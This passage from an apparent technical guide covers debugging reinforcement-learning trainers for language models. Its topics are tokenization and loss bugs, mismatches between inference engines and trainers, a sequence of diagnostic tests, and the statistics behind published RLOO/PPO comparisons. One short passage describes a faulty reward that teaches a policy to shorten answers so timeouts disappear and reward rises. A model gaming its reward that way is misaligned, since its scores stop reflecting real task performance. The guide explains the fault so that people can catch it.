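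The fault occurs only when a run combines that setting with a KL term and the option `use_bias_correction_kl`, so Bajaj's claim that it affects every GRPO run with the setting is too broad. For example, Hugging Face's recipe for GSPO, a method that uses the sequence setting, sets β to 0, so runs that follow it have no KL term and aren't affected. The case study doesn't compare runs with and without the error, so the error's effect on trained models is unknown. A test on the two-token answer above would have exposed the error, because anyone can calculate the correct loss by hand, although Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have done so.

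TRL can use Liger-Kernel, a library of faster GPU routines, to calculate its loss. *Add vLLM importance sampling ratio support for GRPO loss* (yukiu00, 2026) reports that Liger-Kernel ignored the weights TRL uses to correct for differences between vLLM and the trainer. Its gradient norm was about 100 times that of TRL's own code. If the weights account for most of this difference, they must have been around 0.01 rather than close to 1, so TRL's small gradient may also have been a sign of a problem.

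Matching another library doesn't prove that a trainer is correct, either. A proposed change to Liger-Kernel replaces the per-token ratio in its KL correction with a single ratio for the whole answer, to match TRL's code. According to Bajaj, TRL's version was the faulty one.

A trainer that stores answers as text and encodes them again may also train on tokens that the policy never sampled. LMSYS (2026), the organization behind the SGLang engine, explains that a tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, while a model can produce the same text from different tokens. For example, the policy might write "overfit" as "over" and "fit", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, or 0.54 together. If the tokenizer then encodes the word as a single token to which the policy gives a probability of 0.02, the trainer adjusts the wrong token and starts from the wrong probability.

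verl's issue 2165 concerns such a difference between training and generation, and Masters and colleagues report that several users independently reproduced a tokenization fault of this kind in verl. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* lists re-encoding as one of three causes of mismatched probabilities when a trainer gets its rollouts from a server that returns text. The remedy is to pass the generated token IDs to the trainer unchanged. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* adds that if the policy uses tools, the trainer must leave the tools' replies out of the loss, since the policy did not write them.

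Generation can also fail without an error message. In verl's issue 1170, it returned empty strings. Empty answers to the same prompt normally get the same reward, so RLOO and GRPO learn nothing from a group in which every answer is empty. Logging the share of empty answers would show the problem immediately.

yurekami (2025) wrote a fix for how verl limits answer length. If a request specified no maximum, verl set it to the model's total limit minus the actual prompt length. With limits of 1,024 tokens for prompts and 512 for answers, the total was 1,536, so a 100-token prompt allowed an answer of 1,436 tokens. yurekami says this caused delays and wasted computing. It could also affect training if a later step cuts answers to 512 tokens, because the shortened answers lose their end token.

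Errors in the reward function can teach the policy unintended behavior. Verifiers turns an exception into a reward of 0, while TRL records a missing value. Suppose 60% of answers are correct at any length, but the checking program times out on one in five long answers. If each timeout gets a reward of 0, long answers average 0.48 and short ones 0.60. The policy learns to write short answers, and the reward rises as the timeouts disappear.

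Users are unlikely to learn of such failures from the headline result. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular training and evaluation repositories and found none that report the number of failed rollouts next to the score. Of the 51 cases they classified, 31 drop failures without a visible count, 11 include them in the score, and 9 record them elsewhere.

### How two engines come to disagree

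Most large trainers run the policy in two programs. An engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the answers, and a training framework such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, yet they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The differences build up in several steps:

1. **Rounding.** The usual format, bf16, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again after rounding, and so does adding another 1. But 1 + 1 = 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions. GPUs usually add in a more precise format, which makes the error smaller but does not remove it.
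2. **Kernels.** A kernel is a GPU routine for one operation, and different kernels add in different orders. According to the slides *LLM Training Rollout Mismatch*, the trainer processes a complete answer in one pass, while the engine produces one token at a time from stored intermediate results. The two programs also divide the model differently among GPUs.
3. **Batch size.** A kernel may split its sums differently when more answers are in progress. This number changes whenever an answer finishes, so even the engine alone may not repeat its own output.
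4. **Sampling.** The engine picks a token by its own probabilities, and the trainer treats the token as if it had come from the trainer's. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that this turns on-policy training, in which a policy learns from its own answers, into off-policy training, in which it learns from another policy's.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the gap at a token as

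δ = log(probability in the trainer) − log(probability in the engine).

The gaps add up over a whole answer. If δ is 0.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the sum is 10, and the trainer's probability for the answer is e^10, or about 22,000, times the engine's. If δ is −0.01 throughout, the ratio is about 0.000045. If the gaps are the same size but random in sign, they mostly cancel. The sum has a standard deviation of about 0.01 × √1000 = 0.32, and a typical ratio lies between 0.73 and 1.37. A small error that always has the same sign is therefore far more harmful than rounding noise of the same size.

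The sign of δ also helps to find the cause. The average δ on sampled tokens should be slightly negative, because the engine more often picks tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the trainer does. The ratio averages at most 1 over all answers, so no more than one answer in 22,000 can have a ratio of 22,000. If δ is positive on average across many answers, the logged log-probabilities probably don't belong to the distribution from which the engine sampled. PipelineRL had this problem with vLLM V1, which returned probabilities from before the temperature adjustment. For the two tokens in the calculation above, with raw outputs of 2 and 0, the average δ is +0.025.

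A sampling filter can make the average δ clearly negative. If the engine discards the least probable tokens, and these hold 1% of the probability on average, it raises the probabilities of the rest by about 1%. If the trainer uses the full vocabulary, δ then averages about −0.01 per token. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such sampling and reporting differences separately from rounding. The remedy is to report the distribution that the engine sampled from.

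PPO's ratio may not reveal any of this. LeonEricsson (2025), in *[GRPO] Truncated Importance Sampling to address rollout-training mismatch*, notes that TRL recomputed the probabilities of vLLM's answers in the trainer. The ratio then compares the trainer with itself and is 1 before the first update, however much vLLM's own probabilities differ from the trainer's.

### Remedies and their costs

One approach is to make the arithmetic more precise. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes FP16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits, which lowers the largest rounding error from 0.39% to 0.05%. How much this can help depends on answer length. Suppose random gaps have a standard deviation of 0.05 per token and the trainer weights each answer by its ratio. A few answers then get very large weights, so 512 answers of 1,000 tokens carry only as much information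 as 42 equally weighted ones. If the gaps shrink to an eighth, in line with the rounding error, that number rises to 492. For TL;DR summaries of 53 tokens, it is 448 even with the larger gaps. These figures are calculated, not measured, but they show why the problem drew little attention while answers were short.

FP16 gains this precision by giving up range. It can't represent numbers above 65,504 and loses precision below 0.00006. A typical gradient of 0.00003 is below that, so the program has to scale the loss up before computing gradients and then scale the gradients back down. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, warn that overflow can make gradients explode. They also argue that kernels and the division of work among GPUs contribute as much to the mismatch as precision does.

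Thinking Machines Lab instead built batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order at any batch size, so the engine gives the same answer to the same prompt regardless of what else it is processing. The training framework still has its own kernels, so its results can differ from the engine's. If both use matching arithmetic, this gap can disappear. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* uses such a setup for diagnosis. If a run is unstable with the normal engine but stable with the matching one, the mismatch is the likely cause.

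Mixture-of-experts models need an additional remedy because they send each token through a few of many subnetworks (experts), and a tiny rounding difference can change which experts the token goes through. Router replay records the engine's choice of experts and repeats it in the trainer.

Importance correction compensates for the gap without removing it. The trainer multiplies each term of the loss by the ratio of its own probability to the engine's. *Training inference mismatch*, a documentation page from Swift, another training library, gives formulas for computing this weight per token or per answer. Large weights make training noisy, so programs limit them. *QaRL* (2026) describes truncated importance sampling, which caps the weight, and masked importance sampling, which discards samples whose weight is too high. With a cap of 2, a weight of 22,000 becomes 2, but a weight of 0.000045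 is unchanged, so that answer contributes almost nothing to training. Neither method helps when the gap is always negative, which may have happened in the comparison with Liger-Kernel.

*On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that truncated importance sampling improves ordinary bf16 training and keeps training stable even when the engine runs a heavily compressed copy of the policy. TRL added the method in September 2025 and now applies a correction by default when vLLM generates the answers.

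*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a limitation of per-token weights. The weight at token 500 corrects the choice of that token, but the 499 tokens before it still come from the engine's distribution. A weight for the whole answer corrects for those tokens too, but it adds the noise calculated above.

Liu and colleagues instead train the policy to avoid the gap. They subtract the absolute difference between the two probabilities from each token's advantage. On a 1.5B model, this prevented collapse but slowed early learning and worsened the final result. Penalizing only gaps above a threshold worked better, though setting the threshold too high lowered performance again. They also report gains for an 8B model and a 30B mixture-of-experts model. The drawback for a reproduction is that the method adds a second goal that the original run did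 not have.

| Remedy | Cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 throughout | Risk of overflow, and the loss needs scaling | Different kernels and division among GPUs |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Slower generation | Differences from the training framework |
| Last layer in 32 bits | More memory and time in that layer | Rounding in all earlier layers |
| Router replay | Storage for the choices of experts | Rounding within the experts |
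| Weight per token | Some bias from the cap | The tokens before the current one |
| Weight per answer | A few answers dominate, or most drop out | Long answers |
| Penalty on the gap | A changed objective | The engines still disagree |

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2026, divides the mismatch into a numerical part that stays roughly constant and a part that changes as the trainer updates the policy. If this holds generally, rounding alone cannot explain a mismatch that grows during a run, and there must be another cause, such as an engine that still uses outdated weights. But Liu and colleagues found that the mismatch also varied with the sampling temperature, so growth alone does not prove a fault.

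### Eight tests, in order

The tests below start with those that need only one saved batch. A user should stop at the first failure, because later tests rely on what the earlier ones check.

| Test | Expected value | Faults it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tokens and masks | Same IDs in generation and training, and the mask covers only generated tokens | Re-encoding, training on tool replies or padding |
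| 2. Ratio before the first update | 1 for every token | Dropout, wrong temperature, shifted positions |
| 3. KL from the reference policy | 0 at the start, above 0 later | Wrong reference checkpoint, or one that changes with the policy |
| 4. Log-probability agreement | Average δ at or just below 0, small spread | Outdated weights, sampling filters, wrong reported values |
| 5. Loss on a tiny batch | Equal to a calculation by hand | Wrong signs, averages and ratios |
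| 6. Trivial reward | Close to the maximum | Rewards assigned to the wrong answers, weights that don't change |
| 7. Two identical runs | Identical, or a known difference | Missing seeds |
| 8. Resuming from a saved state | No further from an unbroken run than in test 7 | Lost optimizer state, restarted schedule or data |

Token IDs are checked first because the second and third tests can pass on the wrong tokens. If the trainer encodes an answer incorrectly, it uses the same incorrect tokens for the current, old and reference probabilities, and all three agree. The user should compare the lists of IDs directly, including the end token, and test some answers with tool calls if the real run has them.

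The second test applies to PPO and GRPO. The RLOO formula in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* contains no ratio, so RLOO needs the test only in versions that add one, such as TRL's. In bf16, small deviations are normal if the two calculations use different batch sizes. Repeating the test in 32-bit precision separates these deviations from real faults, because rounding errors almost disappear while an error from dropout or a wrong temperature stays the same size.

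The third test uses the same KL estimate as the penalty, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives short code for it. At the start, the trained model and the reference model have the same weights, so the KL should be 0 for every answer. It should then move away from 0 as training proceeds. If the program accidentally uses one copy of the weights for both models, the KL stays at 0 throughout the run and the penalty does nothing.

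In the fourth test, the permitted spread depends on the answer length. For 1,000 tokens, a standard deviation of 0.01 per token gives the typical ratios of 0.73 to 1.37 calculated above. For 53 tokens, a standard deviation of 0.04 per token gives about the same range. The test has to use the sampling settings of the real run, since a temperature of 1 without filters would hide some of the faults.

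Repeating the fourth test after several updates checks that the new weights reach the engine. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists errors in weight transfer among the main causes of faults in large runs on Huawei hardware. Such an error is hard to see at a low learning rate. A bf16 weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of 0.00012, and an update at a learning rate of 3e-6 moves it by at most about a fortieth of that, so rounding to bf16 usually removes the change. *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl* lists this loss among the sources of error in TRL. Raising the learning rate to 1e-4 for the test makes the changes large enough to reveal a missing transfer.

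The fifth test needs only two short answers of different lengths, as long as their tokens have different ratios and the batch includes a KL term. If the lengths were equal or all the ratios were 1, several averaging rules would give the same result, and the error in TRL's KL correction would not appear.

The trivial reward should be for something the policy already does sometimes, such as starting with a particular word. If the policy succeeds 30% of the time and writes four answers per prompt, 75% of the groups contain both successes and failures, and RLOO and GRPO can learn from them. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% of the groups do, and a correct trainer would appear broken. The user should then reverse the reward and check that the policy learns to avoid the word. A constant reward is a useful third case, because RLOO and GRPO should then leave the weights exactly as they were if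 there is no KL term or weight decay. As the example with reversed advantages showed, a noisy fault can still pass the sixth test, so this test can't replace the fifth.

Running the same configuration twice shows how much difference to expect by chance. If rounding changes one token in 10,000, about 10% of 1,000-token answers will differ between the runs, or about 49 in a first batch of 512. Deterministic settings and batch-invariant kernels can delay or prevent these differences. If the runs still diverge, the user should record how many updates that took and how far apart their rewards and KL end up.

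The last test compares a run of 20 updates with one that stops after 10, saves, reloads and makes 10 more. If a linear schedule starts at 3e-6 and ends at 0 after 20 updates, the learning rate should be 1.5e-6 when the second run resumes. If the schedule restarts, the rate will be 3e-6 instead. A missing optimizer state is harder to notice. When a weight's gradient changes sign at random, Adam's running average keeps the typical step at about 0.23 times the learning rate. If the optimizer state is lost, the first step after reloading equals the full learning rate for almost every weight, which is more than four times the typical step. The reward may recover within a few updates, even though the larger step has already changed the policy.

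Some faults occur only in very large models. To reproduce them with less compute, Wang and colleagues remove experts from a mixture-of-experts model until it runs on 50 to 87.5% fewer processors, which reduces the compute needed for a training step by a factor of up to 33.3. They count a fault as reproduced if the smaller model shows the same kind of anomaly, changing in the same direction, even if the numbers differ. In their experiments, this worked for faults in numerical consistency and training stability. A fault that depends on how the program divides the model among many processors might not appear on fewer of them.

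### What libraries test automatically

*The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 313 bug fixes made in 2024 in Transformers and vLLM, on which many trainers depend. In 120 cases (38%), the program ran without crashing but produced wrong results. Of the 230 bugs in Transformers, only 14 caused a test to fail when developers introduced them. This probably understates the value of the tests, because a bug that tests catch before developers merge the code never needs a later fix.

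Jiang and colleagues then checked 139 of the Transformers bugs against the library's existing tests. For 32% of the bugs, no test ran the faulty function. For 42%, tests ran the function but not with the inputs that trigger the bug. For the remaining 26%, the tests ran the faulty lines and still passed, because they checked the wrong thing or too little.

About 40% of the automatic tests in the two libraries compare an output with a stored value, much like the fifth test above. vLLM's tests also often compare its output with that of Transformers, which is related to the fourth test, but an error in Transformers can then pass as correct. Other tests check that text is unchanged after being converted to tokens and back. These don't protect a trainer from re-encoding faults, because the trainer needs tokens to be unchanged after being converted to text and back, which tokenizers don't guarantee.

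The study covers no reinforcement learning trainers. Some of these trainers log the relevant numbers, such as the ratio and KL in TRL's PPO trainer and `mismatch_kl` in prime-rl, but the user still has to check them. TRL's logged ratio is an average that includes later updates, so it can't replace a measurement taken before the first update.

Automatic tests are weakest where users combine several options. Jiang and colleagues describe a model that was tested only with `use_cache=False`, so a bug under `use_cache=True` went unnoticed. The error in TRL's KL correction occurred only when two options were combined. A user should therefore run the fifth test with the exact configuration of the planned run, and again after changing any option that affects the loss.

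## Judging whether a published comparison holds

A trainer can pass every test and still produce a misleading comparison, for example if one method gets more training data or a better-tuned learning rate than the other. The dispute over RLOO and PPO is a good case to examine because Ahmadian and colleagues published enough detail for readers to check their claim, and Hugging Face ran its own test.

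### RLOO against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models on TL;DR and on HH, a set of dialogues from Anthropic in which people marked the better of two replies. For 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 compared each model's answer with the original summary (for TL;DR) or the preferred reply (for HH). The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

| Method | Answers per prompt | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Llama 7B |
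|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving average as baseline | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The paper's introduction reports an advantage over PPO of 3.2% to 20.3%. This range is for vanilla policy gradient, not RLOO, and is 2.8 to 20.3 points when calculated from the win rates in the table. RLOO with four answers per prompt leads PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points.

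Part of RLOO's lead may come from extra data. All methods trained for the same number of steps on a given task and model, and the paper notes that two answers per prompt use half the samples of four. RLOO with four answers therefore learned from about four times as many answers as PPO. REINFORCE with a moving average is a fairer comparison with PPO because both use one answer per prompt. It leads PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points.

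Vanilla policy gradient keeps PPO's value model but drops the clipping and the probability ratio. It also sets λ to 1, so the advantage no longer includes the value model's later predictions. On Llama and HH, Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO's reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0, while turning off clipping made little difference. So most of the 20.3-point gap on that task probably comes from λ, which any PPO user can set to 1.

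The tuning was also uneven. RLOO was tuned over three learning rates and PPO over two, although PPO has more settings that need tuning. The final learning rate was 1e-6 for all methods. On TL;DR, training lasted 600 steps with 512 prompts each, so PPO trained on about 307,000 answers. The Pythia PPO runs by Huang and colleagues used a million, at a starting learning rate of 3e-6. Given the differences in learning rate and number of updates, their runs could move the weights roughly ten times as far. A short run may hurt PPO in particular, since its value model has to learn before its advantage estimates become useful.

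On HH with Llama, models trained with these methods also differ greatly in response length. The table includes RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on the best of several sampled answers, and DPO, a preference method.

| Method | Average length in tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.5 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 39.1 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 47.2 | 55.3 |
| RAFT, 2 answers | 52.8 | 58.4 |
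| RLOO, 2 answers | 58.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 answers | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 answers | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| DPO | 104.4 | 61.9 |

The win rate rises with each increase in reply length up to about 60 tokens. The judge had to pick the more helpful reply, and a 16-token reply often leaves out something useful. Length may therefore explain much of the 32-point gap, and PPO's very short replies may be a sign that the run was poorly tuned. Comparing only replies of similar length, as Huang and colleagues did for summaries, would test whether length explains the gap. The paper's claim that RLOO is robust to noisy rewards and strong KL penalties doesn't help settle the dispute, because the experiment behind it compared RLOO with RAFT, not PPO.

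Another weakness is that Ahmadian and colleagues chose the checkpoint that the training reward model scored highest, as in the trlx attempt at TL;DR, and did not study over-optimization.

Hugging Face reports that its RLOO trainer performs competitively with PPO, which is a weaker claim. Its text gives win rates for RLOO, while PPO's appear only in a chart. The best published results for 6.9B models on TL;DR are close together:

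| | Ahmadian and colleagues | Hugging Face | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | RLOO, 4 answers | RLOO, 2 answers | PPO |
| Win rate | 77.9% | 78.7% | Nearly 80% |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Starting checkpoints | Their own | From Huang and colleagues | Their own |
| Training runs behind the figure | One figure, no interval | One checkpoint | Best of four seeds |

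These figures don't show which method is better, because the judges and starting checkpoints differ. But the figures do make it doubtful that PPO is inherently 10 points worse on this task.

This evidence therefore doesn't settle the dispute. RLOO with four answers per prompt beat one PPO setup in a short training run, and it needs less memory, which is a good reason to try it first. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, by Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), cites the paper for the claim that simple REINFORCE-style methods can match or outperform PPO. Its own experiments include RLOO but not PPO, so the citation adds no new evidence. A decisive test would start both methods from the same checkpoints, give them the same number of answers and tuning attempts, and train each several times.

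### What four runs and 1,000 prompts can show

Two of the four 1B PPO runs by Huang and colleagues failed through over-optimization. The observed failure rate is therefore 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 93%. Four runs with no failures would also leave a wide interval. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of four successes is (1 − p)⁴, which is 2.5% when p is 0.60, so the interval would extend to 60%. Lowering the upper limit to 10% would take about 35 runs with no failures.

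Comparing model sizes is just as uncertain. Suppose none of the eight larger runs failed. If size made no difference, both failures would still be among the four 1B runs 9% of the time (6 of the 66 possible pairs). The 1B models may well be less stable, but these twelve runs alone aren't enough to establish that.

Win rates contain two kinds of chance variation. One comes from the choice of prompts. For a win rate w measured on n prompts, the 95% margin is about

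1.96 × √( w(1 − w) / n ).

For the 64.7% in TRL's PPO benchmark, the margin would be 3.0 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 6.6 with 200.

The squared margin for a difference between two policies is the sum of their squared margins. RLOO's lead of 10.3 points on TL;DR has a margin of about 3.9, so the choice of prompts does not explain it. Vanilla policy gradient's lead of 2.8 points, the low end of the paper's range, has a margin of 4.1, so it could be due to chance. Because both policies answered the same prompts, a paired test, which counts only the prompts where their results differ, would probably be more precise, but it requires the result for every prompt, not just the totals.

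The other kind of variation comes from training. If someone trains the same method again with another seed, the new policy may have a different true win rate. No number of extra prompts can reveal this. Suppose the true win rates of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, a made-up but plausible figure, and each evaluation uses 1,000 prompts:

| Runs per method | Prompts per run | 95% margin for the difference |
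|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9.3 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 8.4 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 4.2 points |

Using ten times as many prompts barely narrows the margin, while training each method five times cuts it by more than half. With five runs the researcher would also have to estimate the standard deviation, which widens the margin to about 4.9. Under the same assumptions, RLOO's 10.3-point lead only just exceeds what two single runs could produce by chance. Detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% probability would take about 20 runs of each method. Few groups can afford this for a 7B model, so published differences of 2 or 3 points between training methods are usually unproven.

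### Repeating the evaluation

Repeating an evaluation takes much less compute than repeating training, and on small benchmarks it can be enough to overturn a result. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each. They changed only the seed for sampling answers, so the differences between a model's scores did not come from training.

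Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 percentage points, and scores on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, by up to 13. One more correct answer adds 3.3 points on AIME, which has 30 questions, and 2.5 on AMC, which has 40. The paper calls variation of 5 to 15 points a standard deviation, but with 30 independently answered questions the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points. The larger figures are more likely the gap between the best and worst runs. For twenty runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, that gap would typically be about 15 points.

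Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs. With a standard deviation of 4 points, ten runs reduce the sampling error to about 1.3 points. The average is then a quite precise measure of the model's performance on those 30 questions, but a poor guide to how the model would do on 30 others.

They also list how the original developers evaluated their models on AIME 2024. Some averaged scores over 64 answers per question, and others used a single answer. The limit on answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. In their own tests, changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8. If a paper copies its baseline's score from another publication, the gap it reports may therefore reflect these differences.

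When models were tested in a common setup, many improvements from reinforcement learning disappeared. Several projects had continued training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from a larger model's solutions. Their improved scores on AIME 2024 were within the range that the starting model reached with different seeds. The gains reported for the OpenRS models were among those that disappeared. Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from base models such as Qwen2.5-Math, although the resulting models often still scored below the instruction-tuned versions. OpenReasoner-Zero was a consistent exception. Models trained with reinforcement learning also scored markedly lower on AIME 2025, which suggests that developers had tuned their methods to the older questions.

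A gain that falls within the range of single runs can still be real. If ten runs of each model have a standard deviation of 4, a 5-point difference between their averages is larger than its margin of error of about 3.5. Comparing the averages and their margins is therefore a better test than checking whether the ranges overlap. The study's models are small and date from early 2025, so its results don't rule out larger gains from longer training or in bigger models.

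### Baselines that could already do the task

A comparison can also exaggerate a gain by understating what the starting model can do. Du and colleagues graded answers both strictly and leniently. Strict grading required the correct number inside a particular wrapper, which the reward also required, while lenient grading accepted the number anywhere. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO mostly taught it to present its answers in the required form. Its strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but its lenient accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is four more correct answers out of 120 questions.

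Showing the model a few solved examples had a similar effect:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Before training, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After training, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| After training, with examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training appears to add 36.4 points if the baseline is prompted without examples, but only 1.2 points if it is prompted with them. On the harder MATH-500, giving the baseline examples reduces the gain from 25.4 to 16.2 points, which is still substantial. The same training can therefore look very effective or almost useless, depending on the benchmark and the prompt.

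Du and colleagues also collected 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong with its most probable answer and the trained model got right. Given 64 tries at each problem, the base model solved all 29. In this sample, training made correct answers more likely but did not make new problems solvable. In a longer run, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues call a modest genuine gain in reasoning. With 120 questions, the margin of error on such a difference is about 12 points, so a larger test would have to confirm the gain.

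### Training on wrong answers

A well-known result on spurious rewards seemed to show that training label quality hardly matters. Zhu and Kang (2026) report in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems with only incorrect reference answers. The model gained up to 24% on MATH-500 and came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Shao and colleagues attributed this to reasoning patterns the model had learned before reinforcement learning.

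Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these "incorrect" answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid solutions, and the checking program sometimes rejected a correct answer because it was written in a different notation. They then checked the whole dataset with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, GPT-5 as judge, and manual checks of samples. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems.

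Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO on the cleaned set of wrong answers scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500, 10.0% lower on AIME and 8.5% lower on AMC than the same model trained on correct data. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Training with random numbers as reference answers made the model worse than it was before training.

The 9-point difference on MATH-500 is larger than the margin of error for 500 questions, about 5 to 6 points. The AIME result is weaker evidence, because 10% of 60 questions is only six questions. Variation between training runs could widen both margins. Zhu and Kang also tested several variants of GRPO on data with half the answers wrong, and report that none made up for the errors. The best variant scored about 3 points below training on correct data on MATH-500, a gap too small to tell whether the variant helped.

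The two error rates are hard to reconcile. If 16.4% of the labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. The first sample may have been unrepresentative by chance, or the cleaning may have missed some correct answers. If the cleaning missed some, the wrong labels probably do even more harm than the experiment showed, so the paper's conclusion would still hold.

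The critique overturns the claim that wrong labels are almost as good as correct ones, but not the observation that a Qwen model can improve when trained on wrong labels. The boxed-answer reward led to similar scores, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from learning the format, as in the experiments by Du and colleagues.

A second experiment used errors that people had actually made. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained mistakes. For all five base models they tried, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected set. If the corrections made no difference, all five models would score higher with the corrected set only 3% of the time, so the result is more convincing than one from a single pair of runs.

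### How the inference engine changes scores

Two groups have measured how much a score depends on the program that generates the answers. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters in five inference engines and in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which served as the reference. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and always selected the most probable token.

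The largest difference was 16.6 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of GSM8K in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama, an engine popular for running models on personal computers. Ollama had added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt and applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared. The penalty is harmful in mathematics because solutions have to repeat numbers. In separate tests, removing the extra token raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7.

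For Llama 3.1 8B, the same two corrections add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly the 9.9-point gap between Ollama and Transformers. Such differences are setup mistakes that users can fix by comparing the token IDs and sampling settings. Rounding and GPU routines caused smaller changes in either direction, up to a few points on GPQA, a science test with 198 questions, where one question is worth half a point.

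Two models usually rank in the same order whichever engine is used, as long as both run in the same one. Pape and colleagues found their five models in the same order as in Transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. In the exception, two models with similar scores swapped places, and one led the other by a single question. But the five models' scores were mostly far apart, while a new training method and its baseline often differ by only a few points.

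The engine can also affect safety test results. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines. Anyone who finds that reinforcement learning made a model 5 percentage points easier to jailbreak should therefore check that both versions were tested in the same engine with the same settings.

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller models in five frameworks on six benchmarks. When the models always chose the most probable token, vLLM's scores matched those from Transformers for Llama and Gemma but differed by 2.5 points on average for Qwen. Llama's scores shifted by 5.5 points in Ollama, while Gemma's never shifted by more than 1 point. Two frameworks that agree for one model may therefore disagree for another.

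The paper attributes about 39% of the variance between frameworks at default settings to the framework itself, and the rest to random sampling and different defaults, though it acknowledges that this split is approximate. Some of the defaults are easy to correct. For example, if the user sets no limit on output length, vLLM stops after 16 new tokens and Transformers after 20, while Ollama has no limit. An answer that needs 30 tokens to reach its conclusion then fails in vLLM and Transformers.

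Many papers don't give readers enough information to check any of this. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers and identified 9,018 that ran open models locally. They found code with a list of software dependencies for 3,860 of these, or 43%. Of the 2,257 papers without code, only 36% named the engine.

### Whether a finding carries over to another algorithm

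A safety study may examine one GRPO checkpoint and draw conclusions about reinforcement learning in general. Du and colleagues offer some evidence on whether this is justified. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as line breaks or arithmetic signs. They applied one autoencoder to the model before, during and after training, so they could follow each feature through the run.

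The researchers compared how much the average activity of each feature changed under GRPO, a stronger GRPO configuration, REINFORCE and RLOO. The average rank correlation between pairs of algorithms was 0.42, where 1 would mean that all features changed in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. Every pair had a positive correlation. The lists of features that GRPO and REINFORCE suppressed most had an overlap of 0.61, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. For the features they strengthened most, the overlap was 0.28. If the lists being compared are the same length, they share about three quarters of their entries in the first case and fewer than half in the second.

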